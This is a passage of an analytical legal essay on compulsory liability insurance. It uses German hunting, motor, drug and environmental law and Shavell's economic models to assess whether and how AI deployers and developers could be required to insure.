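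If the accident happens on 20 May, she receives the same amount even though the contract has ended. The health insurer's €200,000 reduces the harm the hunting insurer is responsible for from €800,000 to €600,000, and the hunting insurer pays up to its €500,000 limit. This follows the natural reading of section 117(3), under which the €200,000 is deducted from the harm, not from the limit.

The hunter gains nothing from this protection. Once the insurer has paid, it can recover the €500,000 from him under section 117(5). The health insurer can claim €200,000 and the hiker her remaining €100,000, so he owes the full €800,000. If he cannot pay everyone, neither insurer may enforce its claim at the hiker's expense. A hunter with an ordinary house and savings could easily be insolvent at this point, and the hiker would then have a direct claim against the hunting insurer for its share.

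On 20 June, the hunting insurer owes nothing. A month earlier, it would have owed the hiker €500,000 for the same injuries. The authority should have taken back the hunter's licence by 20 June. If officials left the notice unread, she could probably seek compensation from the public body that employs them. German courts have allowed such claims against vehicle registration offices that failed to take uninsured cars off the road. Otherwise she depends on the hunter's own money, because hunting has no equivalent of the fund that compensates victims of accidents involving uninsured vehicles.

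If the insurer never notified the authority, its duty to the hiker continues. She would receive €500,000 whether the accident happened on 20 June or the following winter, unless the authority had received confirmation of a new policy in the meantime.

A paid-up €5 million policy would cover the hiker's entire €600,000 and reimburse the health insurer as well. If the hunter stopped paying, the insurer would owe her only the statutory €500,000, both before it ended the contract and during the month after its notice. The statutory minimum therefore matters even where most hunters buy much more, because it is all the insurer owes an injured person when something goes wrong with the policy.

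The €100,000 shortfall in the table results from the sum Parliament chose, and better enforcement would not remove it. If the hunter had injured her with his car instead, the compulsory minimum for personal injury would have been €7.5 million.

### Deliberate harm

Under section 103 of the Insurance Contract Act, a liability insurer does not have to pay if the insured person intentionally and unlawfully caused the harm. A hunter who deliberately shoots a hiker therefore has no cover, and neither does one who did not want to hit her but knew that he might and accepted it.

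The intention has to extend to the harm itself. A hunter who deliberately fires at what he believes is a boar does not intend to injure a person. Even gross carelessness remains insured under this section. Intent can be hard to distinguish from carelessness when a hunter fires close to someone to frighten them, and the insurer has to prove intent to refuse payment.

The rule is partly meant to prevent moral hazard. If insurance covered deliberate injuries, a person could plan an attack and have other policyholders pay for it. Insurers also cannot estimate how likely such a loss is, because the person causing it decides whether it happens.

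Section 117(1) does not help the victim here. It keeps the insurer liable to her when the hunter has breached the contract, but only for risks the insurer accepted, and those never included intentional harm. The hiker with €800,000 of harm would get the same €200,000 from her health insurer and have a claim for €600,000 against the hunter. If he goes through insolvency, his debt for an intentional injury can survive the discharge that wipes out most other debts. This helps her only if he later earns enough to pay it, which is unlikely during a long prison sentence.

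Under Book XIV of the Social Code, in force since 2024, victims of violent crime can receive medical treatment and monthly payments from the state, but no damages for pain and suffering. The motor compensation fund also pays when a driver injures someone deliberately, so lawmakers can protect victims of deliberate injury without making the attacker's insurer pay.

An AI statute that copied section 103 would leave a similar gap if a deployer used a system to defraud or attack people. If the developer had carelessly made the misuse possible, its insurer might still have to pay, because the deployer's intent would not exclude cover under the developer's policy. The victim would need a separate claim against the developer and would have to prove whatever fault and causation the liability rule required.

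## Why states make liability insurance compulsory, and which risks can be insured

States that require hunters or drivers to buy liability insurance usually have two reasons. They want victims to receive the money they are owed, and they want people who could never pay for the harm they might cause to take more care. Any insurer that pays its claims helps victims, but insurance encourages care only if careless customers pay more for it.

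### Getting victims paid

A court can order a careless hunter to pay damages, but few private individuals could pay for a lifetime of care. If he is uninsured, an injured hiker may have to bear much of the loss herself, even though she did not choose the hunter and could not have checked his savings. If all hunters must insure, they share the cost of such injuries through their premiums.

This argument assumes that the injurer's insurance is a sensible way to pay victims, but there are alternatives. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that well-informed victims would buy their own cover against people who cannot pay. A state could also require potential victims to insure, or set up a public fund. German health insurance already covers part of victims' losses by paying for treatment.

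Paying victims through liability claims is also expensive. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, suspects that states require insurance mainly to compensate victims. But he cites an American survey from about 2000 in which victims received only 42 per cent of what defendants paid, while lawyers and others took the rest. He therefore thinks the effect on injurers' behaviour may be the better justification. A hunting claim that a German insurer settles by letter should cost much less than the litigation in that survey.

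### The judgment-proof injurer

Liability encourages care because people expect to pay for the harm they cause, but nobody can lose more than they own. In Shavell's 1986 example, a person with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. That person takes too little care and may also take up a dangerous activity that is not worth its risks to others.

People in this position have little reason to insure voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for damages he would never have had to pay himself. A state that wants such people to be insured therefore has to make insurance compulsory.

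Shavell's model assumes strict liability. The injurer chooses how much to spend on care so as to minimise

x + p(x) × min(L, A)

Here x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of harm at that level of spending, L is the loss and A is the injurer's assets. The most the injurer can lose is min(L, A), the smaller of the loss and the assets. Society should minimise x + p(x) × L, because the victim suffers the full loss however little the injurer owns. An injurer whose assets are smaller than the loss ignores the part of the loss that exceeds them.

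Suppose an operator with €50,000 in assets runs a machine that could cause €500,000 of harm. A precaution costing €10,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. It would reduce the expected harm from €25,000 to €5,000 a year, so it is worth taking.

The uninsured operator does not buy the precaution. Without it, the operator's expected cost is 5 per cent of €50,000, or €2,500. With it, the expected cost is €10,000 plus 1 per cent of €50,000, or €10,500. Any operator with less than €250,000 would make the same choice.

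Now suppose the law requires cover for the full €500,000. If the insurer can see whether the operator has taken the precaution, it can charge a premium of €25,000 without the precaution and €5,000 with it, leaving aside its own costs and profit. Spending €10,000 on the precaution then saves €20,000 in premiums. If the insurer cannot see this, it has to charge everyone the same premium. Taking the precaution no longer lowers the operator's premium, so the insurer expects nobody to take it and charges €25,000.

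| | Expected yearly cost without precaution | Expected yearly cost with precaution | Does the operator take it? | Victim receives after an accident |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| No insurance | €2,500 | €10,500 | No | €50,000 |
| Premium tracks risk | €25,000 | €15,000 | Yes | €500,000 |
| Flat premium | €25,000 | €35,000 | No | €500,000 |

An operator who pays a flat premium can be less careful than one with no insurance. If the same precaution cost only €1,500, the uninsured operator would buy it, because it would lower the expected cost from €2,500 to €2,000. An operator with full cover at a flat premium would not. Shavell proved more generally in 1986 that compulsory full cover leads injurers to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe that care, and no care at all if they cannot. The prediction of no care is extreme because the model leaves out conscience, criminal law and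 the danger to the injurer.

Even a flat premium can improve the decision whether to run the machine at all. Without insurance, the operator will run it for any yearly gain above €2,500, although it causes €25,000 of expected harm. With a premium of €25,000, the operator will stop unless the machine earns at least that much. However, Shavell notes that some people cannot afford the premium even though their activity is worth more than the harm it risks. He considers this less of a problem for firms, which may be able to borrow against future profits.

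A state could instead admit only operators with substantial assets. An operator with €300,000 at stake would take the €10,000 precaution even if no insurer checked. But a minimum asset requirement excludes poorer people whose activity is worth its risks. Shavell finds that an insurance requirement is better if insurers can observe how much care operators take, and that either requirement may be better if they cannot. For hunting, an asset requirement high enough to cover a serious injury would restrict the licence to wealthy people.

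The problem is smaller under fault liability, which applies to shootings, because someone who takes enough care owes nothing. An operator with €220,000 would take the precaution under fault liability but not under strict liability. An operator with €50,000 would skip it under either rule.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds the qualification that care costs a judgment-proof injurer slightly less than it appears to, because money spent on care cannot later be lost to a victim. In the example, this reduces the cost of the precaution by only €100. The article also finds strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem in studies of environmental liability, and cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

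The case for compulsion also depends on who gets hurt. Shavell argues that it is weak when a firm's victims are its own customers, because customers who know about a danger will pay less for the product. That argument doesn't apply to a hiker injured by a hunter, because the hiker is not the hunter's customer. AI systems harm both customers and third parties. A company that buys a faulty coding tool can switch to another supplier, but a job applicant usually has no say in which program ranks the applications.

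### What a private insurer needs

A legal duty to insure works only if insurers are willing to sell the cover. They need many similar risks, losses that are largely independent of one another, and enough information to estimate how often losses occur. The possible loss must have an upper limit, and enough insurers must be willing to compete for the business. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list, condensed from criteria that Berliner published in 1982, and adds that the policyholder must not cause the loss deliberately.

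An insurer that lacks information may charge extra for the uncertainty, which Faure and Li call insurer ambiguity. It also has to tell good risks from bad ones. If everyone pays the same, careful customers may find the policy too expensive and leave, so the insurer keeps the careless ones and has to raise its price. Economists call this adverse selection. Compulsory insurance reduces it, because careful people cannot drop their cover without giving up the activity.

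Independence matters because insurance relies on averages. World Finance's *Correlated risks* gives the example of two policies, each with a 10 per cent chance of a $100 loss. The insurer expects to pay $20 in total whether or not the losses are connected, but the chance of paying on both policies is 1 per cent if the losses are independent and 10 per cent if they always happen together.

The same effect appears in larger groups. Suppose n policyholders face equally large risks. Let s be the standard deviation of one policyholder's loss, a measure of how far it typically lies from the average, and let r be the correlation between any two policyholders' losses. A correlation of 0 means that the losses show no tendency to occur together, while 1 means that they always do. The variance of the average loss, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

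s² × ((1 − r)/n + r)

The formula comes from the variance of the summed losses. Each of the n losses contributes its own variance, s². Each also varies together with the n − 1 others, which adds n(n − 1) terms of r × s². Dividing the variance of the sum by n² gives the variance of the average.

As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r does not change, so the variance never falls below r × s². An insurer can make the average loss as predictable as it likes by adding customers if losses are independent (r = 0), but if they are correlated, adding customers beyond a certain point barely improves predictability.

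Even a small correlation has a large effect. Suppose each policyholder has a 1 per cent chance of causing a €500,000 loss, so the expected loss is €5,000 per policy. The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss per policy.

| Policyholders | Independent losses (r = 0) | Slightly correlated losses (r = 0.01) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | €4,975 | €7,018 |
| 10,000 | €497 | €5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | €50 | €4,975 |

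An insurer with 10,000 independent policies expects to pay €50 million a year, and a year one standard deviation worse than expected costs it about €55 million. If claims on the policies have a correlation of only 0.01, such a year costs €100 million. The insurer must then hold far more capital for the same expected claims, and its customers have to pay for that capital.

### Hunters as an insurance pool

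Hunting meets these conditions well. Germany has more than 400,000 licence holders, and their accidents are of familiar kinds. Allianz (2025) describes three typical claims in a leaflet on its hunting policy: a gunshot injury, a traffic accident caused by a dog, and food poisoning that a buyer blamed on a hunter's game meat. The insurer successfully fought the last claim.

The losses are also largely independent. A careless shot in Bavaria does not make one in Mecklenburg more likely. A faulty batch of cartridges could injure several people in one season, but the manufacturer would normally be liable for that.

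Insurers also have claims records from decades of compulsory cover. Die Bayerische (2025) charges €66.02 a year for a policy without a deductible. Its leaflet describes a hunting dog that knocks down a cyclist, causing more than €7,000 of harm. One such claim equals about 106 years of a single hunter's premiums, so the company must expect such claims to be very rare.

Die Bayerische's policy covers up to €30 million, with a limit of €15 million per person. VGH offers sums insured of €7.5 million, €15 million and €50 million per event, and Allianz offers €50 million or more. Insurers can offer such high sums cheaply because a rifle or a dog rarely injures more than a few people. Several companies sell the cover, so a hunter rejected by one can try another.

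Premiums seem to depend very little on how careful a hunter is. The two prices in die Bayerische's leaflet differ only in the deductible, and choosing a €300 deductible lowers the premium to €49.51. The deductible leaves the hunter with a small share of each loss, but this adds little incentive to take care. A hunter who halves a 1 per cent yearly risk of an accident saves an average of €1.50 a year in deductibles. Insurers can still refuse or drop customers with bad records, but for most hunters the premium is close to the flat one in Shavell's model.

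In hunting, the insurance condition therefore mainly secures compensation, while criminal law and the other licence conditions make hunters take care. Shavell's 1986 article lists criminal liability and safety rules among the alternatives to compulsory insurance. He notes that safety rules can require precautions before someone begins a risky activity, but only if the authority knows which precautions to require. The authority mostly knows this for hunting, since a shooting test and rules on storing guns deal with well-known dangers that the state does not need insurers to discover.

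### Thousands of deployers, one model

AI deployers are numerous enough to form an insurance pool, but they are less alike than hunters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares two voice agents that give customers financial advice. They look similar from outside, but the one with filters on its answers and human supervision carries much less risk than the one without. An insurer would have to examine the systems to price the cover properly.

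The main difficulty is that deployers' losses may not be independent. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other firms build their products, account for more than 80 per cent of deployments. If an update to one model introduces an error, thousands of deployers may have it by the next morning. Suppose half of each deployer's 1 per cent risk comes from failures of the shared model, and each such failure causes a loss at every deployer. The correlation between deployers' losses is then about 0.5. However many deployers the insurer signs up, the standard deviation of the average loss does not fall below about €35,000, seven times the average loss.

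A limit on each policy does not solve this. An insurer that covers 10,000 deployers for €500,000 each could owe €5 billion after one failure. If each policy cost €5,000 a year, the loss would equal a hundred years of premiums. Leung and colleagues conclude that the total loss has no clear upper limit, because the number of firms using each model is large and still growing. They also think customers would not be willing to pay a premium high enough to cover a simultaneous loss.

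Past claims are also a poor guide to future ones. In an analysis of public data from 2023 to 2025, Trout and colleagues estimate that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent, though they warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. They also see signs that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months, so last year's claims may involve systems that did very different work from this year's.

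These problems affect some kinds of AI harm more than others. Leung and colleagues find that false statements by an AI system meet all six of their criteria. If one airline's chatbot invents a refund policy, the airline's loss is little evidence that other companies will have one. Dependence on a shared model, however, fails the criteria of independence, maximum loss and affordability. The same chatbot can therefore involve both an insurable risk and one that private insurers can hardly carry.

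Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers should, for now, exclude losses caused by failures at the model provider, and use exclusions and lower limits more generally to control simultaneous losses. This would make voluntary cover for deployers easier to sell, but it fits poorly with compulsory insurance. A patient harmed by a faulty update needs compensation as much as one harmed by a mistake in the hospital's own settings, yet with the exclusion, insurance would cover only the second. German courts might also reject the exclusion because it endangers the purpose of the insurance.

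Deployers can reduce the correlation themselves, for example by keeping a second provider's model ready. This helps if the first model goes offline or someone notices a fault in it, but it does nothing for people already harmed by an error that nobody noticed. The largest simultaneous losses would need other arrangements, such as state guarantees.

### When compulsory cover makes sense for AI

Faure and Li would make insurance compulsory only if evidence shows that a particular use of AI can cause serious damage and that the liable party could become insolvent as a result. In their view, the European Parliament's 2020 resolution failed this test because it required insurance for every high-risk system.

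They also want enough cover to be available before the duty to insure takes effect. As in car insurance, the duty should fall on one party, and victims should have a direct claim against the insurer. If nobody can establish which AI system caused the harm, a guarantee fund may have to pay.

Faure and Li prefer a broad duty of financial security to a duty to buy insurance, based on experience in other industries. BP had no insurance for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 and paid from its own resources. Shipowners share the cost of oil pollution through mutual associations, and many hospitals share malpractice risks similarly. The same arrangement might suit hospitals that use AI for diagnosis, because they understand each other's work better than an outside insurer does. But self-insurance protects victims only if the firm still has the money when they claim, so an authority would have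 to keep checking its finances.

They also warn against making a firm prove that its AI system did not cause the harm. If the system is too opaque for the firm to prove this, its insurer could have to pay for harm that the firm did not cause. A rule meant to help victims could therefore make the risk uninsurable.

Hunting meets most of these conditions. The harm from a gunshot can cost far more than a private person's savings, and insurance is widely available. Accepting only insurance goes against Faure and Li's advice, but it costs hunters little because policies are available for about €66 a year.

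Evidence of serious damage from AI has grown since Faure and Li wrote. Trout and colleagues describe wrongful-death lawsuits that they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, partly because the defendants are wealthy. That wealth also makes the lawsuits weak evidence of insolvency. A large developer can pay such a claim from its own funds, but a small clinic or start-up might not be able to. Under Faure and Li's test, the case for compulsory cover is therefore stronger for smaller operators and for losses that even a large firm could not absorb.

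Insurers have objected to compulsory AI cover. In *New liabilities*, an article in Insurance Europe's annual report, Visser (2022) argues that compulsory insurance works only with sufficient claims data, similar risks, several competing insurers and enough reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves). He writes that AI covers too broad a range of uses to meet these conditions. He argues that a duty to insure would be counterproductive and that insurers should be free to develop new products as data become available. He adds that some high-risk uses, such as vehicles and aircraft, already fall under compulsory insurance rules.

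Visser's objection is strong against a single duty for all high-risk AI, which the European Parliament had proposed, but weaker against a condition attached to one kind of permit. Lawmakers required insurance for hunting rather than for everything people do with dangerous objects, and insurers could then study hunting accidents. A condition for surgical robots alone would likewise give insurers a group of fairly similar risks. It could also produce the missing claims data, although operators would pay high premiums in the meantime.

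Some insurance professionals are now more optimistic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose contributors include employees of Generali and QBE, argues that insurers could offer a single large company cover worth billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. Its lead author works for a company that specialises in AI insurance and so has an interest in the market's growth. Even if the forecast is right, separate conditions for each use of AI would not make the losses independent, because a surgical robot and a program that ranks job applicants may run on the same model.

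## Other German permits that require proof of cover

German law requires cover against claims for many activities besides hunting, including some that can hurt far more people than a hunting accident can. The rules differ in who must hold the cover, what form it may take and what the authorities can do when it is missing. Two of the duties, for genetic engineering and for hazardous industrial plants, date from 1990 and appear never to have taken effect.

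### Guns and shooting ranges

The rule most similar to the hunting requirement is in the Weapons Act. Section 4 requires anyone applying for a permit to carry a gun in public, or to shoot outside a shooting range, to prove that they have €1 million of liability insurance for personal injury and property damage combined. Proposals to tighten the Act in 2024 left this condition unchanged (DJV 2024). A permit merely to own a gun does not require insurance, so a sports shooter can keep a pistol at home without any.

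Hunters do not need a carry permit while they hunt, because their hunting licence takes its place. A bodyguard needs the permit and must therefore have twice as much cover for injuries as a hunter, although a hunting rifle is at least as dangerous as a pistol. Parliament set the two sums in different statutes and has not aligned them.

The operator of a shooting range also needs a permit. Section 27 requires liability insurance of at least €1 million, plus accident insurance for the people who help run the shooting, covering at least €10,000 for death and €100,000 for disability. Accident insurance pays whether or not anyone is liable, so a range supervisor disabled by a freak ricochet would receive something, while a hiker hit by a careful hunter's ricochet normally gets nothing from the hunter's liability insurer.

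### Cars and drones

The compulsory insurance most Germans know is motor insurance. Under the Compulsory Insurance Act (*Pflichtversicherungsgesetz*, Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 1965), the keeper of a vehicle must insure it for at least €7.5 million for personal injury, €1.3 million for property damage and €50,000 for purely financial loss. The keeper is the person who decides how the vehicle is used and pays its running costs, usually the owner. Proof of insurance is a condition for registering a car, but not for obtaining a driving licence. Anyone who knowingly drives an uninsured car, or lets someone else drive it, risks up to a year in prison and may lose the car.

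The keeper is also strictly liable and, unlike the driver, cannot escape liability by proving that they were not careless (Armbrüster 2020, *New technologies. Political, legal, economic and factual impact in Germany*). There are narrow exceptions, for example if someone took the car without permission and the keeper was not at fault. In return, the law caps strict liability for injuries at €5 million per accident. In 2017, Parliament raised the cap to €10 million for highly and fully automated vehicles because it could not yet fully estimate the danger they pose.

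Armbrüster wrote before Germany admitted driverless vehicles. A 2021 law allows them in approved areas if a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely, is responsible for them. A Bundestag (2026) research paper on automated driving treats the supervisor as a new party who can be liable, and the keeper's policy must cover the supervisor too.

Suppose a driverless car knocks down a cyclist because its software misclassified her as a shadow. Like any motor accident victim, she can claim from the keeper's insurer, whether the software, a sensor or the supervisor failed. But the insurer may not be able to recover the money from the manufacturer. Armbrüster points out that the manufacturer can avoid strict product liability if the state of science and technology when it put the car on the market did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In that case, keepers pay for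 the defect through their premiums.

German law therefore already has a working insurance rule for one kind of AI system, the driverless car. Lawmakers needed to make only small changes because strict liability and compulsory cover for cars already existed. But the keeper of a driverless car can be strictly liable for up to €10 million for injuries, while being required to have only €7.5 million of insurance for them.

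Drone keepers are strictly liable under the Aviation Act and must insure against that liability. According to the reinsurer Deutsche Rück's guide *Die neue Drohnenverordnung* (2017), the Act caps liability for an accident involving an aircraft under 500 kilograms at 750,000 special drawing rights (a unit based on several major currencies), or roughly €900,000. Most drone operators must register and give their policy number, but the duty to insure also applies to drones too light to need registration. No authority checks the cover for those drones before their first flight.

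### When an insurer must accept the customer

Unlike hunting insurers, motor insurers generally cannot turn applicants away. Section 5 of the Compulsory Insurance Act obliges every company authorised to sell motor liability insurance in Germany to give vehicle keepers the compulsory cover.

The insurer may refuse an applicant only if its business plan excludes the applicant's region or type of customer, or if it has had certain problems with the same applicant before. The Act lists these problems as threats or fraud, false statements in an earlier application, unpaid premiums, and a contract that the insurer ended after an accident. A competitor therefore normally has to accept an applicant whom another insurer dropped after an accident.

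For motorcycles, ordinary cars and small estate cars, an insurer that does not refuse an application in writing within two weeks is treated as having accepted it at its general rates. The insurer can instead make a different written offer within that time, but only if the risk is demonstrably higher. The two-week rule does not apply to taxis and hire cars, though their keepers still have a right to cover.

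A similar duty on AI insurers to accept nearly every applicant would answer Faure and Li's objection that compulsory insurance turns insurers into licensors. But those insurers could not keep a reckless operator off the market, so the state would have to do all the screening, as it does with driving tests and vehicle inspections.

The duty also depends on insurers wanting to sell the cover. It binds only companies that sell motor insurance, and they stay in the market because it is large and well understood. The Act requires annual joint statistics on the number and cost of claims. If lawmakers required the few insurers now selling AI cover to accept every applicant, some would probably stop selling it. Unless the law also controlled prices, the rest could quote a premium that nobody would pay.

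### Medicines

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide, sold in Germany as Contergan, caused severe malformations in thousands of children. Parliament responded with the Medicines Act of 1976. Under section 84, the company that markets a medicine is strictly liable if the medicine, used as intended, kills someone or seriously damages their health, and if its harmful effects go beyond what medical science considers acceptable. The company is also liable for harm caused by inadequate instructions.

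Section 88 of the German Medicines Act caps a drug company's liability for harm from a medicine at €600,000 for one person, or a pension of €36,000 a year. If the same medicine harms several people, the company owes at most €120 million in total, or pensions of €7.2 million a year. Section 94 requires the company to have cover for these amounts. A small maker of cough syrup needs the same €120 million of cover as a multinational, though its premium should be far lower.

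The cap applies to each medicine, however many patients take it. If a drug injures 1,000 people and each loses €300,000, their claims total €300 million. The cap is €120 million, so each person receives 40 per cent of their loss, or €120,000. Victims who can prove that the company was careless can claim the rest under the Civil Code, but the compulsory cover does not have to include it.

No insurer wanted to bear a possible loss of this size alone, so German insurers formed a reinsurance pool, the Pharma-Rückversicherungs-Gemeinschaft, to share it. The cap made this easier because the members knew the most they could lose on each drug.

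A company that sells a medicine without cover commits an offence punishable by up to a year in prison, but missing cover is not a ground for refusing to authorise the medicine, so insurance is not strictly a condition of authorisation. The rule for clinical trials is closer to the hunting model. A company may normally test a medicine on people only if it has insured them, with at least €500,000 for death or permanent inability to work. This insurance must pay even if nobody is liable, which would also suit patients on whom a hospital tests an AI system.

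### Guarantees instead of insurance

The Medicines Act requires financial security (*Deckungsvorsorge*), which a company can provide through a bank's promise to pay instead of insurance. The Environmental Liability Act, in the text published as Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg's *Umwelthaftungsgesetz (UmweltHG)* (1990), also allows the federal government or a state to give the promise. Under that Act, a bank's promise is acceptable only if it is as secure as liability insurance.

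A bank guarantee protects victims but does not relieve the company of the loss. If a chemical plant causes €30 million of harm, its liability insurer pays and bears the loss, apart from any deductible. A bank that pays under a guarantee will demand the €30 million back from the company. The bank therefore mainly checks whether the company can repay it, and has less reason to check how likely the plant is to leak. But a guarantee creates little moral hazard, because a solvent company still bears the whole cost of an accident.

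This option matters most where few insurers sell the cover, because it lets a financially sound company operate even if they refuse to insure it. Hunters would gain little from it, since they can buy insurance cheaply and often could not offer the collateral a bank would want. Officials would have to check the wording of each guarantee, because an insurer's duties to victims under the Insurance Contract Act do not automatically apply to a bank.

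Public bodies are often exempt. The federal government, the states and cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants do not have to insure their cars, but they must pay victims as an insurer would, up to the compulsory minimum. The Environmental Liability Act exempts the same bodies from its requirement to arrange cover. If an AI statute followed this pattern, a private clinic would need a policy for a system that a state-run hospital could use without one.

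### Two duties without a regulation

The Environmental Liability Act makes operators of listed industrial plants strictly liable for harm that spreads through soil, air or water. It caps liability at €85 million for death and injury and another €85 million for property damage. Section 19 requires operators of the especially dangerous plants on a second list to provide financial security. If an operator fails to do so, the authority may close the plant, and the operator can go to prison for up to a year.

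Section 20 requires a government regulation to specify the date from which operators need security, the amount, and the authority that insurers notify when cover ends. Until the government issues that regulation, the duty has no starting date or amount. A Bundestag paper from the early 1990s complained that the government had not met its obligation to issue it, and no regulation appears to have followed.

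Genetic engineering law has the same gap. The Genetic Engineering Act of 1990 makes operators strictly liable for up to €85 million. Section 36 requires the government to issue a regulation requiring financial security from plants that work at the higher-risk safety levels 2 to 4 and from anyone who releases modified organisms. By 1992, a Bundestag paper had proposed letting operators tie the security to a whole plant as well as to individual projects. Legislators drafting an AI statute would face a similar choice between insuring a developer once and insuring each use of its models.

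In February 2025, the Justice Ministry asked the German Insurance Association (GDV) about cover for these plants. GDV replied in *Gentechnikgesetz (GenTG)* (2025) that there were about 2,000 approved plants at safety levels 2 to 4. Most of them, such as university laboratories, would probably be exempt. The association knew of no shortage of cover for the others and no problems with paying claims. In June 2026, its Lobbyregister entry, *Deckungsvorsorgepflicht für gentechnische Anlagen* (2025), still described the ministry as examining whether a duty to have cover was necessary.

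GDV also warned that a regulation could force plants to close because insurers would no longer cover them. This seems to conflict with its assurance that cover is available. GDV explained that only a few insurers offer the cover, after assessing each plant individually, and that many general business policies exclude genetic engineering. It said a standard requirement would limit what insurer and customer can agree and make the cover more expensive. The association has an interest in avoiding regulation, but the argument is plausible, and AI insurers who write individual policies could make it too.

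Lawmakers can avoid this kind of delay, as Austria did. JUSLINE's *§ 79j GTG Deckungsvorsorge* reproduces the Austrian provision, which sets, in the Act itself, a minimum of €4,069,700 per event and names the authority that receives insurers' notices. The minimum is almost exactly 56 million schillings, so it has evidently not changed since Austria adopted the euro.

The German gap shows that parliament can announce a duty to insure without settling how much cover is enough, and that a government can then put off the question indefinitely. Meanwhile, victims have a strict liability claim of up to €85 million against an operator who may not have the money. Thirty-six years without a known problem do not show that compulsory cover is unnecessary, because serious accidents at such plants are rare and the record may reflect good safety rules or luck.

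According to another Bundestag paper, the operator of the Envio plant in Dortmund transferred assets to a related company while contesting the amount of security it had to provide, and then became insolvent. A licence condition prevents an operator from running a plant without security during such a dispute, because the applicant cannot start until it has cover.

Germany's motor insurance rules prevent such delay. Parliament put the minimum sums in an annex to the Act, so the duty to insure applies without further steps, and allowed the Justice Ministry to change them later. An AI statute could set its starting date and first minimum in the same way.

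### How the rules change with the danger

| Activity | Who must hold cover | Amount | Accepted form | If cover is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a gun, or shooting outside a range | Permit applicant | €1 million | Insurance | No permit |
| Shooting range | Operator | €1 million, plus accident cover for helpers | Insurance | No permit |
| Motor vehicle | Keeper | €7.5 million for injury, €1.3 million for property, €50,000 for financial loss | Insurance | No registration; prison or a fine for driving |
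| Drone | Keeper | Enough for liability of up to 750,000 special drawing rights | Insurance | Flying breaches the Aviation Act |
| Medicine | Company that markets it | €600,000 per person, €120 million per medicine | Insurance or bank guarantee | Prison or a fine for selling |
| Genetic engineering | Operator of a riskier plant or a release | Not set | Insurance or state guarantee | Duty apparently not in force |
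| Hazardous plant | Operator | Not set | Insurance, state or bank guarantee | Duty apparently not in force |

Where one failure can injure many people, German law usually makes the operator strictly liable and caps the amount. For medicines, insurers also share the loss through a pool, and nuclear law has more elaborate arrangements. Hunting law has none of these features for shootings. A careless hunter's liability is unlimited, but an ordinary insurer can carry the risk alone because a shooting injures few people at once.

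An exception to the pattern is that a drone keeper is strictly liable while a hunter with a rifle is not, although the rifle is more dangerous. This difference probably has more to do with history than with danger, because drones fall under the general liability rule for aircraft.

The laws on medicines, genetic engineering and hazardous industrial plants also help victims prove what harmed them. Under the Environmental Liability Act, courts presume that a plant caused the damage if it was capable of doing so. The presumption does not apply if the operator met its safety obligations and nothing went wrong in the plant's operation. Where only one plant is in question, the presumption also does not apply if something else could have caused the damage. The victim can demand information about the equipment and the substances released. Someone shot in a hunting accident rarely needs such help,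 but a patient harmed by an opaque AI system might.

Section 37 of the Genetic Engineering Act goes further. A company that markets an authorised product containing modified organisms cannot defend itself by arguing that nobody could have discovered a defect caused by the genetic engineering. Armbrüster describes the same defence for makers of automated cars. Developers of frontier models could also use it for a capability that their tests missed, so lawmakers would have to decide whether to allow it.

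Motor insurance is the best German model for AI that controls a vehicle or a robot, since each machine has a keeper and its accidents resemble those of older machines. Medicines law is a closer precedent than hunting law for a model that thousands of deployers use, because in both cases one company puts a single product on the market and a hidden defect can injure many people before anyone notices. But a medicine's composition stays the same after authorisation, while a developer may update a model every few weeks. The Medicines Act also imposes strict liability only for death and damage to health, so a similar rule for AI would not cover an applicant whom a faulty hiring program rejected.

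## Which AI permit could carry an insurance condition, and who would hold it

Compulsory insurance works for driverless cars because nobody can register a car without it. Most other AI systems need no licence or approval that an authority could withhold. Lawmakers who wanted to copy the hunting rule would first have to find or create an AI permit that they could make conditional on insurance.

### What the AI Act checks

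The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems much as older EU laws regulate toys and lifts. Before selling a system, the developer must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human supervision.

Developers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. In this procedure, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* calls internal control, the firm checks its own quality management and technical documents. A company that sells hiring software therefore needs no permission to put it on the market.

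Developers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside check unless they have fully applied official technical standards. Makers of medical devices and certain other products follow the procedure in the product's own law, which for riskier devices usually involves a notified body. This is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has authorised to check products. In the other seven areas, developers assess their own systems, but the Commission can require outside checks there if self-assessment works badly and there are enough notified bodies.

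A notified body's certificate is the closest thing in the Act to a hunting licence, because the body can refuse, suspend or withdraw it. But developers of biometric systems can generally choose which notified body to pay for the assessment, whereas hunters have to apply to the authority where they live.

Developers must also register themselves and most listed systems in an EU database before marketing those systems, according to *Article 49*, activeMind.legal's reprint of the provision. No authority has to approve the entry. Lawmakers could add a field for a policy number, as Germany does for most drones, but somebody would still have to check the policy and act when it ended.

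National authorities can take an AI system off the market under the procedure described on the European Commission's *Article 79* page. An authority that has good reason to think a system is dangerous must examine it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, and can ban it from the national market if the firm does not comply. This resembles the withdrawal of a hunting licence, except that missing insurance is not a ground for it, because the Act does not require developers or deployers to insure.

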